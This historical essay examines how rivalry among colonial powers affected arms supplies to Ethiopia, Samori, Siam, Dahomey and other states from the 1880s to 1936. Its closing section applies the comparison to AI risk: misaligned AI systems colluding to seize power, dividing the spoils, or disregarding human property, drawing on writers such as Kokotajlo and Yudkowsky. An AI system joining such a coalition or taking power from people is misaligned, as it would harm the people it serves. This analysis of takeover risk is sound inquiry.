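Refilling spent cartridges lasted longest. The Sudanese were still reusing the same brass cases in the 1930s, more than thirty years after the British controls began. They used match heads as primers, or wrapped a British .303 cartridge in leather to fill the Remington's larger chamber. Sir Angus Gillan, a district commissioner, thought a person would be very unlucky to be hit by such a bullet beyond 150 yards, though it made a nasty wound at close range. Such ammunition was good enough for hunting and feuds, but not for fighting an army with magazine rifles.

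Captured ammunition ran out much sooner. The Mahdists seized more than a million rounds when they took Khartoum in 1885, only about 40 for each of the roughly 25,000 Remingtons they had captured by then. They also took the city's cartridge factory, but it could not sustain its wartime output into the 1890s.

Samori's store at Tukoro is the clearest case of a stockpile with the wrong things in it. Besides the 80,000 empty cases, Legassick's notes record 50,000 kilograms of powder, enough for ten million cartridges at Remington's powder charge. The figure looks too high, and some of the powder may have been for muskets, but even a hundredth of it would have filled every empty case in the store.

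## When the suppliers agreed: Ethiopia from 1906 to 1936

In May 1897, fourteen months after Adwa, Menelik signed a treaty with Britain that let firearms for the emperor cross British territory, subject to the Brussels Act. In return he promised to do all he could to keep arms from passing through his country to the Mahdists, Britain's enemies in Sudan. The text is in HKinTexts, an online collection of British official papers. Menelik now had legal access to the sea through British as well as French territory, and Italy had recognised his independence. Ethiopia lost this advantage over the next four decades because Britain, France and Italy, which controlled the coast, reached agreements with one another.

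### The agreements of 1906

Britain, France and Italy signed a treaty about Ethiopia in London on 13 December 1906. *The League of Nations, Ethiopia, and the Making of States*, a study of Ethiopia's standing in international law, traces the treaty to Menelik's failing health. The treaty was also part of the settlement between Britain and France. *Great Britain, France, and the Ethiopian Tripartite Treaty of 1906* (2014) argues that the two governments had kept their Ethiopian quarrels out of the already difficult talks on the Entente Cordiale.

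In a 1906 agreement, Britain, France and Italy promised to preserve Ethiopia's territory and to interfere in its affairs only with one another's consent (U.S. State Department, 1906). If the existing order broke down, they would act together to protect their own interests. Britain's interests lay in the Nile basin, Italy's inland of Eritrea and Italian Somaliland, with a strip of land to connect the two, and France's around Djibouti and its railway to Addis Ababa.

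Ethiopia was not a party to the agreement. According to Hansard, a minister told the Commons on 10 December, three days before the signing, that Menelik had thanked the three governments but stipulated that the agreement must not limit his sovereign rights.

The three powers also made a separate agreement on arms that month. The American ambassador in Paris sent Washington a copy, printed as McCormick, *Ambassador McCormick to the Secretary of State*. France promised to supervise arms imports strictly at Djibouti and Obock, Britain at Zeyla, Berbera, Aden and Perim, and Italy at Massawa and Assab. They would allow arms through only if the Ethiopian government asked. Its request had to name the recipients, state the type and quantity of weapons, and certify that nobody would resell them. The three powers also agreed to press Menelik to ban the arms trade inside his country.

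To stop smuggling by sea, the powers agreed to exchange yearly lists of the dhows, or local sailing boats, that could fly their flags. France let British and Italian officials inspect dhows under the French flag in British and Italian waters. In the same years, French protection of merchants at Muscat was still blocking British efforts to stop the arms trade there.

The suppliers' agreement covered transit. A Belgian or German firm could still sell rifles to Menelik, but the rifles had to land at a port controlled by one of the three powers. Under the new rules, Djibouti was supposed to apply the same conditions as Zeyla, so a British official could no longer argue, as one had in 1891, that arms should be let through because Djibouti was open.

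Regional lords and private traders now needed a request from Menelik's government to import arms, which gave him control similar to what he had lost when the Treaty of Wuchale collapsed. But the agreement set no limit on how long the powers could take to answer a request, and it did not oblige them to grant one.

Arms got past the controls, and British officials were still complaining about Djibouti in 1918. The agreement mattered more as a framework the three powers could use to refuse Ethiopia arms together, if they ever wanted to.

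### New rules after the First World War

The war left Europe with enormous stocks of surplus weapons. In September 1919 the victorious powers and several other states signed an arms convention at Saint-Germain-en-Laye. In the *Convention for the Control of the Trade in Arms and Ammunition* (HM Stationery Office, 1919), signatories promised to export artillery, machine guns and modern rifles only to meet the needs of signatory governments. They also banned imports, except under special licence, into all of Africa apart from Algeria, Libya and South Africa. Siam signed the convention, but Ethiopia did not.

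The convention did improve on the Brussels Act in one respect. A state that had to import arms through a neighbour's territory could now claim transit as a right, if it guaranteed that the arms were for its own government. But the neighbours' envoys, who in Ethiopia's case represented Britain, France and Italy, would judge whether it had kept its word. They could jointly suspend all transit if they found its explanations unsatisfactory, and could also refuse transit if disorder in the importing country threatened their territory.

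The convention never came fully into force. According to Hansard, the foreign secretary, Sir Austen Chamberlain, told the Commons in April 1928 that Britain, France, Italy, Belgium and Japan had agreed in 1920 to apply its rules to the prohibited areas anyway. Britain applied them fairly thoroughly to Abyssinia, as Europeans usually called Ethiopia. An official memorandum in HKinTexts describes an export order that let British firms send aircraft, bayonets, swords and lances under a general licence to every destination except Abyssinia.

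Ethiopia's regent, Ras Tafari, tried to improve the country's position by joining the League of Nations, founded in 1920 to keep the peace. *The League of Nations, Ethiopia, and the Making of States* reports that access to arms was one of the arguments he used to persuade the empress, the great lords and the clergy. France supported the application because trade with Ethiopia went through Djibouti. British officials had doubts, and one feared that "France would flood the country with rifles" on the pretext of helping Ethiopia suppress slavery.

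The League's Assembly admitted Ethiopia unanimously in 1923, but on conditions. According to Hansard, Ethiopia declared that it recognised the existing system of arms controls as binding and would follow the principles of the 1919 convention. It thus formally accepted rules that the powers had made without it, though membership gave it a forum in which to protest.

Competition between the neighbours had not quite ended. In 1928 Chamberlain said that Britain had kept the arms rules but was not satisfied that all the other parties had. He refused to say who was supplying arms, because he was trying to arrange a conference. Given the old British complaints about Djibouti, he probably meant France.

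### The treaty of 1930

That conference led to a treaty, which Ethiopia, Britain, France and Italy signed in Paris on 21 August 1930. Ethiopia had not been a party to the agreement of 1906. The treaty's purpose, as given in its full title in UK Parliament's *Treaty between His Majesty, in respect of the United Kingdom* (1930), was "regulating the Importation into Ethiopia of Arms". Ras Tafari became Emperor Haile Selassie in 1930. According to TWL Ethiopia's *Mussolini and Ethiopia*, the other three signatories recognised the emperor's right to import arms for defence. All four ratified the treaty on 19 February 1932.

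In February 1931 a member of Parliament complained that France and Italy were both sending arms to Ethiopia in breach of the treaty. The foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, replied that the treaty's purpose was "to regulate, not to prohibit" imports, according to Hansard.

The treaty still treated Ethiopia differently from its neighbours. According to Hansard, Anthony Eden, a Foreign Office minister, explained in May 1935 that it had created a special regime for Ethiopia, whereas nobody had defined Italy's rights in this way. Italy could import what it liked, and in any case made most of its own weapons. Ethiopia had a legal right to buy arms, but it needed a foreign government to license the export and Britain or France to allow transit.

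Haile Selassie's largest known purchases came from small European states with arms industries. In the first half of 1935 he went to the railway terminus to take delivery of 400 machine guns, 20,000 rifles and six million cartridges from Czechoslovakia and Belgium. Time called this perhaps the most public purchase of munitions on record. The figures came from the emperor himself, who presumably wanted Italy to hear them.

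Papers Past's *Abyssinian Arms* reprints a *Manchester Guardian* summary of an article that argued for a large Italian build-up. The article put arrivals from Europe between January and mid-April at about 10,000 Mauser rifles, two million cartridges and 200 machine guns. The Italian side also had a reason to exaggerate, and some of these weapons may be the ones the emperor inspected. Papers Past's *Hopelessly Armed* reports that in July the *Times* correspondent in Addis Ababa thought Ethiopia had at most 30,000 modern rifles, including automatic ones, and 15 million modern cartridges. Most soldiers still carried rifles from the 1870s and 1880s that fired plain lead bullets.

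### France and Britain step aside

The crisis that led to war began in December 1934, when Italian and Ethiopian troops clashed at Wal Wal, about 100 kilometres inside Ethiopia. On the night of 6–7 January 1935, Pierre Laval, the French foreign minister, met Mussolini in Rome and told him that France was economically "disinterested" in Ethiopia.

In the 1890s France had helped to arm Menelik because Italy was allied to Germany. By 1935 France wanted Italy's help against Hitler's Germany, so Ethiopia lost France as a supplier. In June 1935 a British committee under Sir John Maffey concluded, in a secret report, that no vital British interest required Britain to resist an Italian conquest of Ethiopia.

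Ethiopia sent Britain an official note about arms on 10 July. According to Hansard, the foreign secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, told the Commons on 25 July that Britain would let arms for the Ethiopian government cross British territory, as Article 9 of the 1930 treaty required, and that he understood France took the same view. But he said Britain would not license arms exports to either Italy or Ethiopia for the time being, because it did not want to prejudice a peaceful settlement.

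Ethiopia kept its transit rights but lost access to British factories. Five days later the British government rejected the pending applications. A list in HKinTexts gives the details.

| Applicant | Arms for Ethiopia refused on 30 July 1935 |
|---|---|
| B.S.A. Guns | 5,000 rifles with bayonets, 2.5 million cartridges, 24 machine guns |
| Soley Armament Company | 10,000 rifles, 10,000 cartridges, and one more rifle with its bayonet |

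The single rifle was presumably a sample. The refused rifles equalled half the modern rifles the *Times* correspondent thought Ethiopia had, and the refused cartridges equalled a sixth of its stock. The same list records one refusal for Italy, of two sets of the gear that lets a machine gun fire through an aeroplane's propeller.

France joined Britain in the ban. Belgium stopped a cargo that Haile Selassie had already paid for, and dockers at Antwerp unloaded it. In August the United States passed a Neutrality Act that banned arms sales to both sides. The emperor complained to the *Sunday Times* that Italy was a manufacturing country working "day and night" to equip its soldiers, while his own people could buy only a few rifles and guns abroad.

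Arms were already getting past the embargo before the war began. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Arms to Abyssinia* (1935), the *Times* correspondent reported in late September that the Belgian cargo was on its way after all. It consisted of 1,700 rifles, 2,300 carbines and ammunition, worth £25,000 in total. The newspaper printed the ammunition as seven billion rounds, but given the cargo's value, the intended figure was probably seven million. Swiss anti-aircraft guns had also reached Addis Ababa, with Swiss instructors.

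Italy invaded on 3 October. On the 11th a committee of League members adopted a proposal, printed in the Irish Statute Book, that governments immediately cancel their restrictions on arms for Ethiopia and ban arms for Italy. Italy protested. Britain's ban on arms for Ethiopia had lasted less than twelve weeks. The New Zealand Herald's *The Arms Embargo* (1935) reported that Britain's Board of Trade would take licence applications once the full committee had approved the decision, which was expected on 14 October.

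### What arrived

A week later the *News Chronicle* reported that guns and ammunition were pouring into Ethiopia. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Arms for Ethiopians* (1935), an unnamed military authority thought that at this rate the Ethiopians would be irresistible in guerrilla warfare within three months.

The official figures, reported in Hansard, are smaller. In the four months to January 1936, Britain exported two million cartridges worth £8,350, one revolver, and 550 swords, bayonets and similar arms to Ethiopia, but no rifles or machine guns. The orders refused in July had evidently not gone ahead, whether because the emperor had run short of money or found other sellers.

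The largest recorded deliveries of the war came through Berbera, in British Somaliland. In June 1936 the colonial secretary listed everything landed there for Ethiopia since the start of sanctions (Hansard):

| Item | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Rifles | 14,000 |
| Machine pistols | 1,020 |
| Cartridges | 14,520,000 |
| Anti-tank guns | 36 |
| Anti-aircraft machine guns | 8 |
| Grenades | 13,000 |
| Bombs | 321 |
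| Swords and lances | 480 |

Most of this seems to have come on one steamer, the *Santa Maria*. The Ashburton Guardian's *Much War Material* (1936) lists its cargo as 10,000 Mausers, 1,200 automatic rifles, 30 anti-tank guns, six automatic guns and 15 million cartridges. Two million of the cartridges were British, and the rest came from Stettin, a German port. Lorries took the cargo to the southern border for Ras Desta's army, which was facing the Italian general Graziani.

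The report is dated 24 February 1936, nearly seven months after Britain refused the July orders. By then the Italians had broken the emperor's main army in the north. The cargo roughly doubled Ethiopia's stock of modern cartridges, but soldiers on the northern front could not have used them in the battles of January and February.

The bans of July to October explain part of this delay. Sellers had to wait for licences, then ship the goods round Europe and through the Suez Canal, and Berbera had no railway inland. Dominion's *Ship That Nobody Wants* (1936) describes a ship, also called *Santa Maria*, that left Finland on 20 April with 40 machine guns, three aeroplanes and two tons of TNT, and reached Gibraltar after Ethiopia had collapsed. Britain would not let it unload, so it anchored off the Channel Islands.

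### Germany as a holdout

The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from exporting war material. In May 1935 Eden told the Commons he had no information that Germany was breaking the ban. But according to TWL Ethiopia, Germany secretly supplied Haile Selassie with three aeroplanes, more than sixty cannon, 10,000 Mausers and ten million cartridges. Hitler wanted to annex Austria, which Mussolini opposed, and hoped that a long African war would keep the Italian army busy.

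Germany's supply of arms is the clearest case of supplier rivalry in Ethiopia after 1906, and it resembles France's support for Menelik before Adwa. But Germany held no port near Ethiopia, so although it could sell weapons that other powers would not, it needed those powers to let them through Djibouti or Berbera. Its aim was also limited, because it only needed Ethiopia to hold out for a time.

TWL Ethiopia says that Mussolini did not know about the German weapons. He may have suspected, because the article that argued for an Italian build-up had already accused Germany of supplying rifles, machine guns, anti-aircraft guns and Junkers aeroplanes by the Djibouti railway. The 10,000 Mausers and most of the cartridges may be the ones the *Santa Maria* carried. If so, the German supplies and the Berbera deliveries are largely the same weapons and should not be added together.

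### The two armies

Italy sent an army about five times as large as the one it used in the previous war. No source gives complete inventories for both sides, so the table compares what Italy used in single battles with what Ethiopia is known to have received in the whole period. The Italian figures come from TWL Ethiopia's *Anglo-French Diplomacy, and the Initial Italo-Ethiopian Campaign of 1935-6*.

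| | Italy | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 170 at Amba Aradam, February 1936 | three from Germany |
| Artillery | 280 cannon at Amba Aradam | more than 60 cannon from Germany, 36 anti-tank guns through Berbera |
| Cartridges | made at home | at most 15 million modern ones in July 1935, 14.5 million more through Berbera |
| Gas | mustard gas, in large quantities | none known, and 500 masks on the *Santa Maria* |

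At Adwa Menelik had about three-quarters as many cannon as the Italians. Forty years later Italy used several times as many cannon in a single battle as Ethiopia is known to have bought abroad for the war. Ethiopia's 15 million cartridges came to 500 for each of its 30,000 modern rifles, about half the ratio Siam had ordered from Japan in 1902, and Ethiopia also needed some of them for its machine guns. At the original Maxim's 600 rounds a minute, 400 machine guns would take 25 minutes to fire six million cartridges, the whole consignment that the emperor had shown to the press.

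The Ethiopians could still win battles without weapons to match Italy's. The first Italian commander, De Bono, advanced slowly, reaching Makalle only on 8 November, and Mussolini dismissed him. At the end of 1935 Ethiopian forces counter-attacked, and Ras Imru beat Italian colonial troops at the Dembeguina pass. Some Italian observers called this a "black period".

TWL Ethiopia's *League of Nations Sanctions* documents Mussolini's response. On 28 December he authorised the new commander, Badoglio, to use any kind of gas "even on a vast scale", although Italy had agreed to an international ban. On 5 January he suspended the order, except in cases of supreme necessity, because of upcoming League meetings in Geneva. He renewed it about two weeks later.

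The Italians then stopped the offensive with artillery, tanks, bombs and mustard gas. At one point at Amba Aradam, their aircraft dropped forty tons of bombs in five hours. They dropped as much as eighty tons on Imru's army as it retreated. Imru recalled that his men had held firm under bombing and disabled tanks with their bare hands, but could do nothing against gas. The Italians had also broken the Ethiopian codes and could read the emperor's radio messages.

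The emperor's armies were divided as well. His former son-in-law, who governed eastern Tigray, defected to Italy at the start of the war, and another northern governor was in secret contact with the Italians. By contrast, the northern lords had brought their rifles to Menelik's side before Adwa.

### Did the embargo cause the defeat?

The League's sanctions applied to Italy alone and reopened the arms trade with Ethiopia within about ten days of the invasion. The common view that an even-handed embargo disarmed Ethiopia fairly describes British policy from July to October 1935 and the American law, but not these sanctions. Swissinfo, for instance, writes that the arms embargo applied to both sides although only Italy had an arms industry.

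The strongest evidence that the embargo hurt Ethiopia concerns timing. Mussolini wanted to take Addis Ababa before the rains, which he expected towards the end of June 1936, but in November 1935 his army was barely moving. If the 15,000 British rifles and the Belgian cargo had reached the northern armies by then, the Ethiopians would have been better armed for their December counter-offensive. A longer war would have cost Italy more of its gold. Its central bank's reserves had already fallen from 5.8 billion lire at the end of 1934 to 3.9 billion by 20 October 1935.

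The rifles, cartridges and 24 machine guns that Britain refused to let Ethiopia buy would have done little against 170 Italian aircraft or mustard gas. The ban lasted less than twelve weeks, too short a time to have created the gap in aircraft and artillery. Ethiopia had held a recognised right to buy arms since 1930 but had hardly used it in Britain. According to Hansard, the Board of Trade received only three applications to export arms to Ethiopia in the twelve months to 29 July 1935, excluding those for single guns and one that the applicant withdrew. It granted one of the three.

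Poverty probably explains much of this, along with the older restrictions, which had made a large, modern army hard to build since 1906. The two are hard to separate. Some arms got past the controls, so an emperor with more money could have bought more, while a country with its own port could have spent the same money sooner and with less risk of losing a cargo.

Britain and France could have done more to stop Italy by obstructing it directly than by arming Ethiopia. They left oil out of the sanctions and kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. The League's ban on arms for Italy made little difference, since Italy produced its own. Mussolini later told Hitler that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw from Ethiopia "within a week". He may have been exaggerating, because Italy could still have bought oil from the United States, which was outside the League. But in November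 1935 he was worried enough to warn Laval that he would regard an oil embargo as an unfriendly act.

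## Is rivalry necessary, and is it enough?

Ethiopia could import arms fairly freely while France and Italy were at odds, but had much more difficulty once they were not. This suggests that weak states get arms when strong ones quarrel, which could mean that rivalry is necessary or that it is sufficient. It is necessary if weak states never get arms without it, and sufficient if they always get arms with it.

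Rivalry among the powers is not necessary if even one ruler obtained arms without it, and it is not enough if even one ruler surrounded by rival powers did not obtain them.

### The argument and its weak points

The general argument concerns a ruler whom one power wants to conquer.

1. That power will not arm him.
2. Its rival may.
3. He can pay.
4. The arms can reach him.
5. He can keep them working.
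6. Therefore he gains arms.

Rivalry looks necessary because of premise 1, since a ruler who can buy arms from his future conqueror does not need its rival. It looks sufficient only if all the other premises hold, and even then the ruler has at most a good chance of getting arms, because the rival may refuse to sell.

Italy supplied Menelik with thousands of Remington rifles and then invaded, which is the obvious objection to the idea that a power will not arm those it means to conquer. The idea could still be true if Italy wanted an ally when it sold the rifles and decided on conquest only later. But it would then be less useful, because a government can change its aims long before the rifles wear out.

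Abdur Rahman could not count on a rival power to step in, because Russia had agreed to leave Afghanistan to Britain. Neither could Madagascar, because Britain preferred good relations with France.

Mehrl, Seussler and Thurner (2023), in *Sharing rivals, sending weapons*, tested both ideas on a later trade in heavier weapons. For each year from 1920 to 1939, they recorded whether each of 55 countries had sent each of the others at least one military aircraft, warship or armoured vehicle. This happened in only 1.8 per cent of possible cases. Rivalry between two countries did not reliably make a sale between them less likely, perhaps because governments had little control over their manufacturers. American firms, for example, were still exporting military aircraft to Japan in 1938. But rivalries and sales were both rare, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

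A shared enemy made a sale more likely. Each one raised the chance by up to one percentage point, a large increase given that the average chance was 1.8 percent. Mehrl and colleagues explain that arming an enemy's enemy lets a government leave the fighting to somebody else. France's support for Menelik fits this well, and so does Germany's secret help to Haile Selassie. The effect was weaker in their second statistical model. They also left out rifles and tested only whether weapons were sent, not how many.

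The war itself can affect a ruler's ability to pay for arms. Samori lost the Buré goldfield to the French and had to buy most of his modern rifles afterwards, partly with jewellery collected from his subjects. A ruler with a subsidy, like Abdur Rahman, may not need to pay, but then he depends on his patron's goodwill.

Rivalry most often failed to help buyers with transit, as in the cases of Germany's weapons for Ethiopia in 1935 and the Hotchkiss guns that India stopped on their way to the emir of Afghanistan.

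Modern weapons needed cartridges, so a rival power had to keep selling ammunition for years, and rivalries did not always last that long. Samori's store of 80,000 empty cartridge cases shows how hard it was to maintain a supply. Siam had a different problem in 1893, when its new guns were in good order but their crews barely knew how to fire them.

The weakest part of the argument that rivalry was necessary is its unstated assumption that only the would-be conqueror and its rivals had arms to sell. Armstrong sold guns to Siam because Siam could pay. Samori bought arms through Monrovia, in independent Liberia. Basotho men bought muskets from dealers at Kimberley, which was under the same Crown as the colony that later tried to disarm them.

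Rivalry between states is therefore not strictly necessary. These buyers needed a seller and a route that their enemy did not control at the time. For an inland ruler with a hostile neighbour, a rival power's port was often the most likely place to find both.

### Seven cases compared

| Buyer | Number of suppliers | Their relations | Access to a coast | Means of payment | Arms obtained | Outcome |
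|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, to 1896 | Three main ones | Italy against France and Russia | Through French and Italian ports | Ivory, silver | Tens of thousands of breechloaders, 42 guns | Beat Italy in 1896, fell to it in 1936 |
| Afghanistan, 1880–1901 | One | Britain and Russia were rivals, but Russia had agreed to stay out | Through British India | British subsidy | Some guns and rifles, and its own factory's output | Kept its ruler but not its foreign policy |
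| Siam | Several | Firms competed; Britain and France agreed to leave the centre alone | Its own port | State revenue | Coastal guns, repeaters, warships | Lost outlying land, stayed independent |
| Samori | Merchants in at least two ports | Britain and France were rivals, then both fought him | Through Freetown and Monrovia | Gold, ivory, captives | About 6,000 breechloaders, no artillery | France captured him in 1898 |
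| Madagascar | Unclear | Britain stood aside for France | Its own ports, six with a French bank's agents | Taxes | Too few to equip 20,000 men in 1895 | France took the capital in 1895 |
| Basutoland | Many dealers | Competitors under one administration | None, guns came overland | Wages | Mostly muskets, some breechloaders | Resisted disarmament, returned to direct British rule |
| Persian Gulf (Afghan and frontier buyers) | Many dealers, with rifles from at least five countries | Britain banned the trade, France stayed outside the ban | Muscat, then by boat to Persia | Cash | About 20,000 rifles in 1909 | Supply dried up after 1912 |

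The number of suppliers is a poor guide to whether a state survived. Afghanistan survived with one supplier, while Samori's state fell despite having several. Relations between the powers are a better guide, although agreement between them was not always bad for the weaker state. Such agreements kept at least one power out of Siam and Afghanistan, but Britain's agreement with France let France into Madagascar.

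### Dahomey and its German suppliers

Dahomey, a kingdom on the coast of what is now Benin, met nearly every condition in the argument. German Togo lay to its west and British territory to its east, and France wanted the land between them. In October 1890 its king, Behanzin, signed an agreement that accepted French control of Porto Novo and let the French stay in the port of Cotonou, in return for 20,000 francs a year. EBSCO, an online reference work, reports that Dahomey then bought modern weapons from German merchants. France soon attacked.

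HistoryNet, the site of a popular military magazine, gives more detail, but it cites no sources and its language is often contemptuous of Africans. In its account, the German firm Wölber and Brohm supplied Mauser rifles from a warehouse at Whydah, on the coast, and British ships landed Remingtons. The king also had Krupp field guns and European instructors. In 1891 French troops captured and shot four of the instructors, three Germans and a Belgian.

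Slavery may have helped to pay for the weapons. A German captain, Karl von Gravenreuth, bought 370 enslaved men and women from the king for the police force that Germany formed in Cameroon in October 1891, according to *West African Members of the Police Force in the German Colony* (German History in Documents and Images). It is unclear whether he paid in arms.

HistoryNet credits France's rivals with arming Dahomey, but the sellers it mentions are a trading firm and unnamed ships. As with Samori's suppliers in Freetown, profit explains the trade at least as well as government policy does.

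France invaded Dahomey in August 1892 with fewer than 4,000 men under Colonel Alfred-Amédée Dodds. On 19 September Dahomean troops attacked the French camp at Dogba before daylight and nearly broke in. Lebel rifles, artillery and a gunboat's machine gun killed almost a thousand of them. Many Dahomeans fired from the hip, and in a later battle their Krupp shells flew over the French line. By mid-October sickness, wounds and exhaustion had left Dodds with little more than 1,500 fit men. But Behanzin also faced smallpox and a revolt of slaves on the palm plantations, and the French took his capital, Abomey, in November.

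Dahomey had rival powers on both sides, a coast, an income and modern rifles, but it lost its capital within three months. Competing sellers could arm the kingdom, but neither Germany nor Britain fought to save it.

### Do buffer states survive?

Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. The study used event history analysis, a statistical method that here estimates how a state's risk of dying depends on its circumstances. Each rival fears that the other will seize the land between them, and neither can make a believable promise to leave it alone, so each has a reason to move first. Siam and Afghanistan, the usual examples of states that survived because they lay between rivals, are therefore not typical.

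The publisher's summary of Fazal's *State Death*, a later book, allows for rare exceptions in which something limits the neighbours' resources or incentives. Siam fits because of the Anglo-French declaration of 1896. Its promises were probably believable, since each power would quickly have noticed a breach by the other, and Britain had shown in 1893 that it might fight. Afghanistan also fits, since Britain had occupied Kabul and found the country too costly to hold.

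Other researchers have questioned whether buffer status is the real cause of state death. In *When States Die*, Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012) found that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicted it, so disputes might both attract rivals to a country and destroy it. In *How States Die*, Lemke (2025) widened the data to include "territorial contenders", which govern land and people but lack diplomatic recognition. In one chapter, *Political Geography and the Survival of States*, he tested the territorial explanation against Fazal's and found strong support for the danger of being a buffer, but none for the idea that territorial disputes explain that danger. Buffer states also lost more wars.

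These studies also give little support to the idea that arms helped states survive. Fazal found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival, and Lemke found none between strength and survival. States that won conflicts did not survive longer either. But a state's overall strength is not the same as its stock of rifles when a particular expedition arrives. Samori's and Menelik's rifles certainly made them harder to conquer, and Ethiopia remained independent for forty years after its victory at Adwa.

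Whether a state survived depends on the definition. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen define state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy. By that definition, Afghanistan died in 1880 and was restored in 1919, although an Afghan emir ruled in Kabul throughout. The British patronage that kept Abdur Rahman on his throne would then also have ended his state. Ethiopia would have died in 1889 if Menelik had accepted the Italian text of the Treaty of Wuchale.

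### What clients gain from competing patrons

Cooley's *Great Games, Local Rules* describes similar bargaining in more recent times, with Central Asian governments learning to play Russia, the United States and China off against one another for their own domestic political ends. An extract in *Harper's* (2012) describes how local elites used the competition to demand private benefits. A government's gains do not necessarily benefit its people, and this was also true of the earlier arms trade. Menelik used his rifles to conquer the Oromo, and Abdur Rahman used his subsidised army mostly against other Afghans.

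According to the Hollings Center's review of *Great Games, Local Rules*, Cooley's patrons compete less often than they grudgingly coexist and avoid getting in each other's way, much as Russia stayed out of Kabul.

*The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that a client whose patron cuts off its weapons may give in, bargain, endure the loss or find a new source. The client's choice depends on whether another supplier is available and whether it believes the patron cares about its security. The dissertation finds that this explanation fits Iraq from 1958 to 1982 and Pakistan from 1947 to 1981. It also fits the earlier cases. Menelik had other suppliers and no longer trusted Italy, so he bought elsewhere. Abdur Rahman had no other supplier, and in 1893 he gave up claims on the frontier in return for more money and the right to import arms.

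A client may also get more from its patron without a competing supplier. *Arms for influence?* finds that American arms sales did not give the United States leverage and instead gave its junior partners openings to influence it, and that the partners were especially good at extracting more resources. This resembles the emir's position, since Britain needed him and could not easily replace him. Kinsella (1998), in *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict*, expects dependence to have the opposite effect, because a buyer with one or a few suppliers risks losing them in a crisis and so has a reason to be cautious.

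Governments still argue, as the French foreign minister Flourens did in 1888, that a customer they refuse will buy from somebody else. The Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* questions this defence of American arms sales. The center's researchers argued in Defense One (2023) that changing suppliers is expensive, that exporters may agree to refuse the same customer, and that some advanced systems have only one maker. Flourens's argument was stronger for rifles, because dozens of firms and dealers could supply them.

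### The limits of the comparison

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of this many possible causes. Even if each of the four conditions in the table (suppliers, their relations, a coast and money) is treated as simply present or absent, there are 16 combinations. Adding difficult terrain, disease and a strong state makes 128, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them.

The cases are also famous, often because the buyers succeeded or fought a well-known war. A fair test of whether rivalry makes arms easier to get would include rulers who lived between rival powers and got none, but they left few records in the European archives. Many states could have been such cases. Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization* describes a count of non-Western states, which fell in number from about 1816. Some, such as Herat (1829–1863), lasted only a few decades.

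The statistical studies have a related problem. Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011*, point out that the Correlates of War list of states, a standard source for such work, includes only states that had diplomatic relations with Britain and France. It also leaves out many middle-sized states before 1920. A state like Samori's, which had no legation in Europe, could easily be missing.

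Rivalry may look more important than it was because it also produced records. Italian, French and British officials counted one another's shipments to Ethiopia because they were competing there. The same trade could have left little trace where no rival was watching. The seven cases are also not separate tests, because Britain and France appear in almost all of them and their wish for better relations with each other affected several at once.

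Some other explanations can be checked against the cases. Disease alone did not save Madagascar, where it killed more than a third of the French force and France still won. Terrain probably helped Ethiopia, Afghanistan and Basutoland, which are all mountainous, but parts of Samori's country were also hard to cross and he was still defeated. Revenue mattered wherever the buyer had to pay.

State strength is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Madagascar's conscripts fled and Dahomey's slaves rebelled, while Menelik's lords brought their own men to Adwa. But Menelik's rifles had helped him build his state, so its strength was partly a result of the arms trade.

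Comparing one state with itself at two dates removes some of these difficulties. Ethiopia had the same mountains and the same enemy in 1896 and 1935, while France had gone from opposing Italy to seeking an alliance with it. But Italy had also acquired aircraft and mustard gas, and it sent a far larger army.

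## Whether divisions among AI systems could help humans in the same way

Some people who write about the risks of AI have asked whether humans could one day be in Menelik's position. Several AI systems might become more capable than people, and some might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their makers and users did not intend. If those aims conflicted, people might get one system's help against another, as Menelik got French rifles while Italy was trying to control his country. But the systems might instead reach a deal that harmed people, as Britain and France harmed Madagascar's rulers when they settled their quarrel over the island.

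### A forum comment of 2019

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, took the pessimistic view in a comment on an internet forum in 2019. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Kokotajlo imagined a Native American who reasoned this way about Europeans and advised his tribe to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power. He thought the advice would have been disastrous, because the European powers fought each other constantly and still divided up Africa and Asia more or less peacefully. He expected AI systems to compete just as hard and still leave humans out of whatever deal they reached. (He quoted the comment as three years old when he criticised Hanson's essay *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022).)

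He returned to the idea in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war while conquering Peru. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler used these divisions to prevail. He supposes the Spaniards were "united in the ways that mattered".

The arms trade supports Kokotajlo's comment only in part. France and Italy stayed at odds over Ethiopia long enough for Menelik to arm tens of thousands of men and win at Adwa, which is close to what Kokotajlo says did not happen in Mexico or Peru. But by 1906 Britain, France and Italy had made an agreement about Ethiopia without including it. His comment fits the end of most of these rivalries better than their early years.

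### Why one system might side with people

Misaligned AI systems may have aims that differ from one another's as well as from people's. If several were planning to seize power together, one could gain by exposing the rest. People could encourage this by openly offering a reward, while the plotters would have to negotiate in secret.

People can also use courts to enforce their promises, but AI systems that plan to break the law can't use courts to enforce their promises to each other. Each system would also know that its partners were willing to deceive. One government or company could make the offer without all of humanity agreeing to it.

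Guive adds in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems might respect human property for selfish reasons. If a coalition of them took everything that people owned, each member would have to fear that the others would take its property next. Guive's example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war, yet they leave Alaska alone.

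Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this argument in "Won't AIs need the rule of law?", part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking his hens' eggs. AI systems could likewise respect each other's property and ignore people's. European governments behaved rather like this. They recognised one another's colonial claims, and taking land from an African ruler did not make them doubt that their own borders were safe.

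### How the strong might settle

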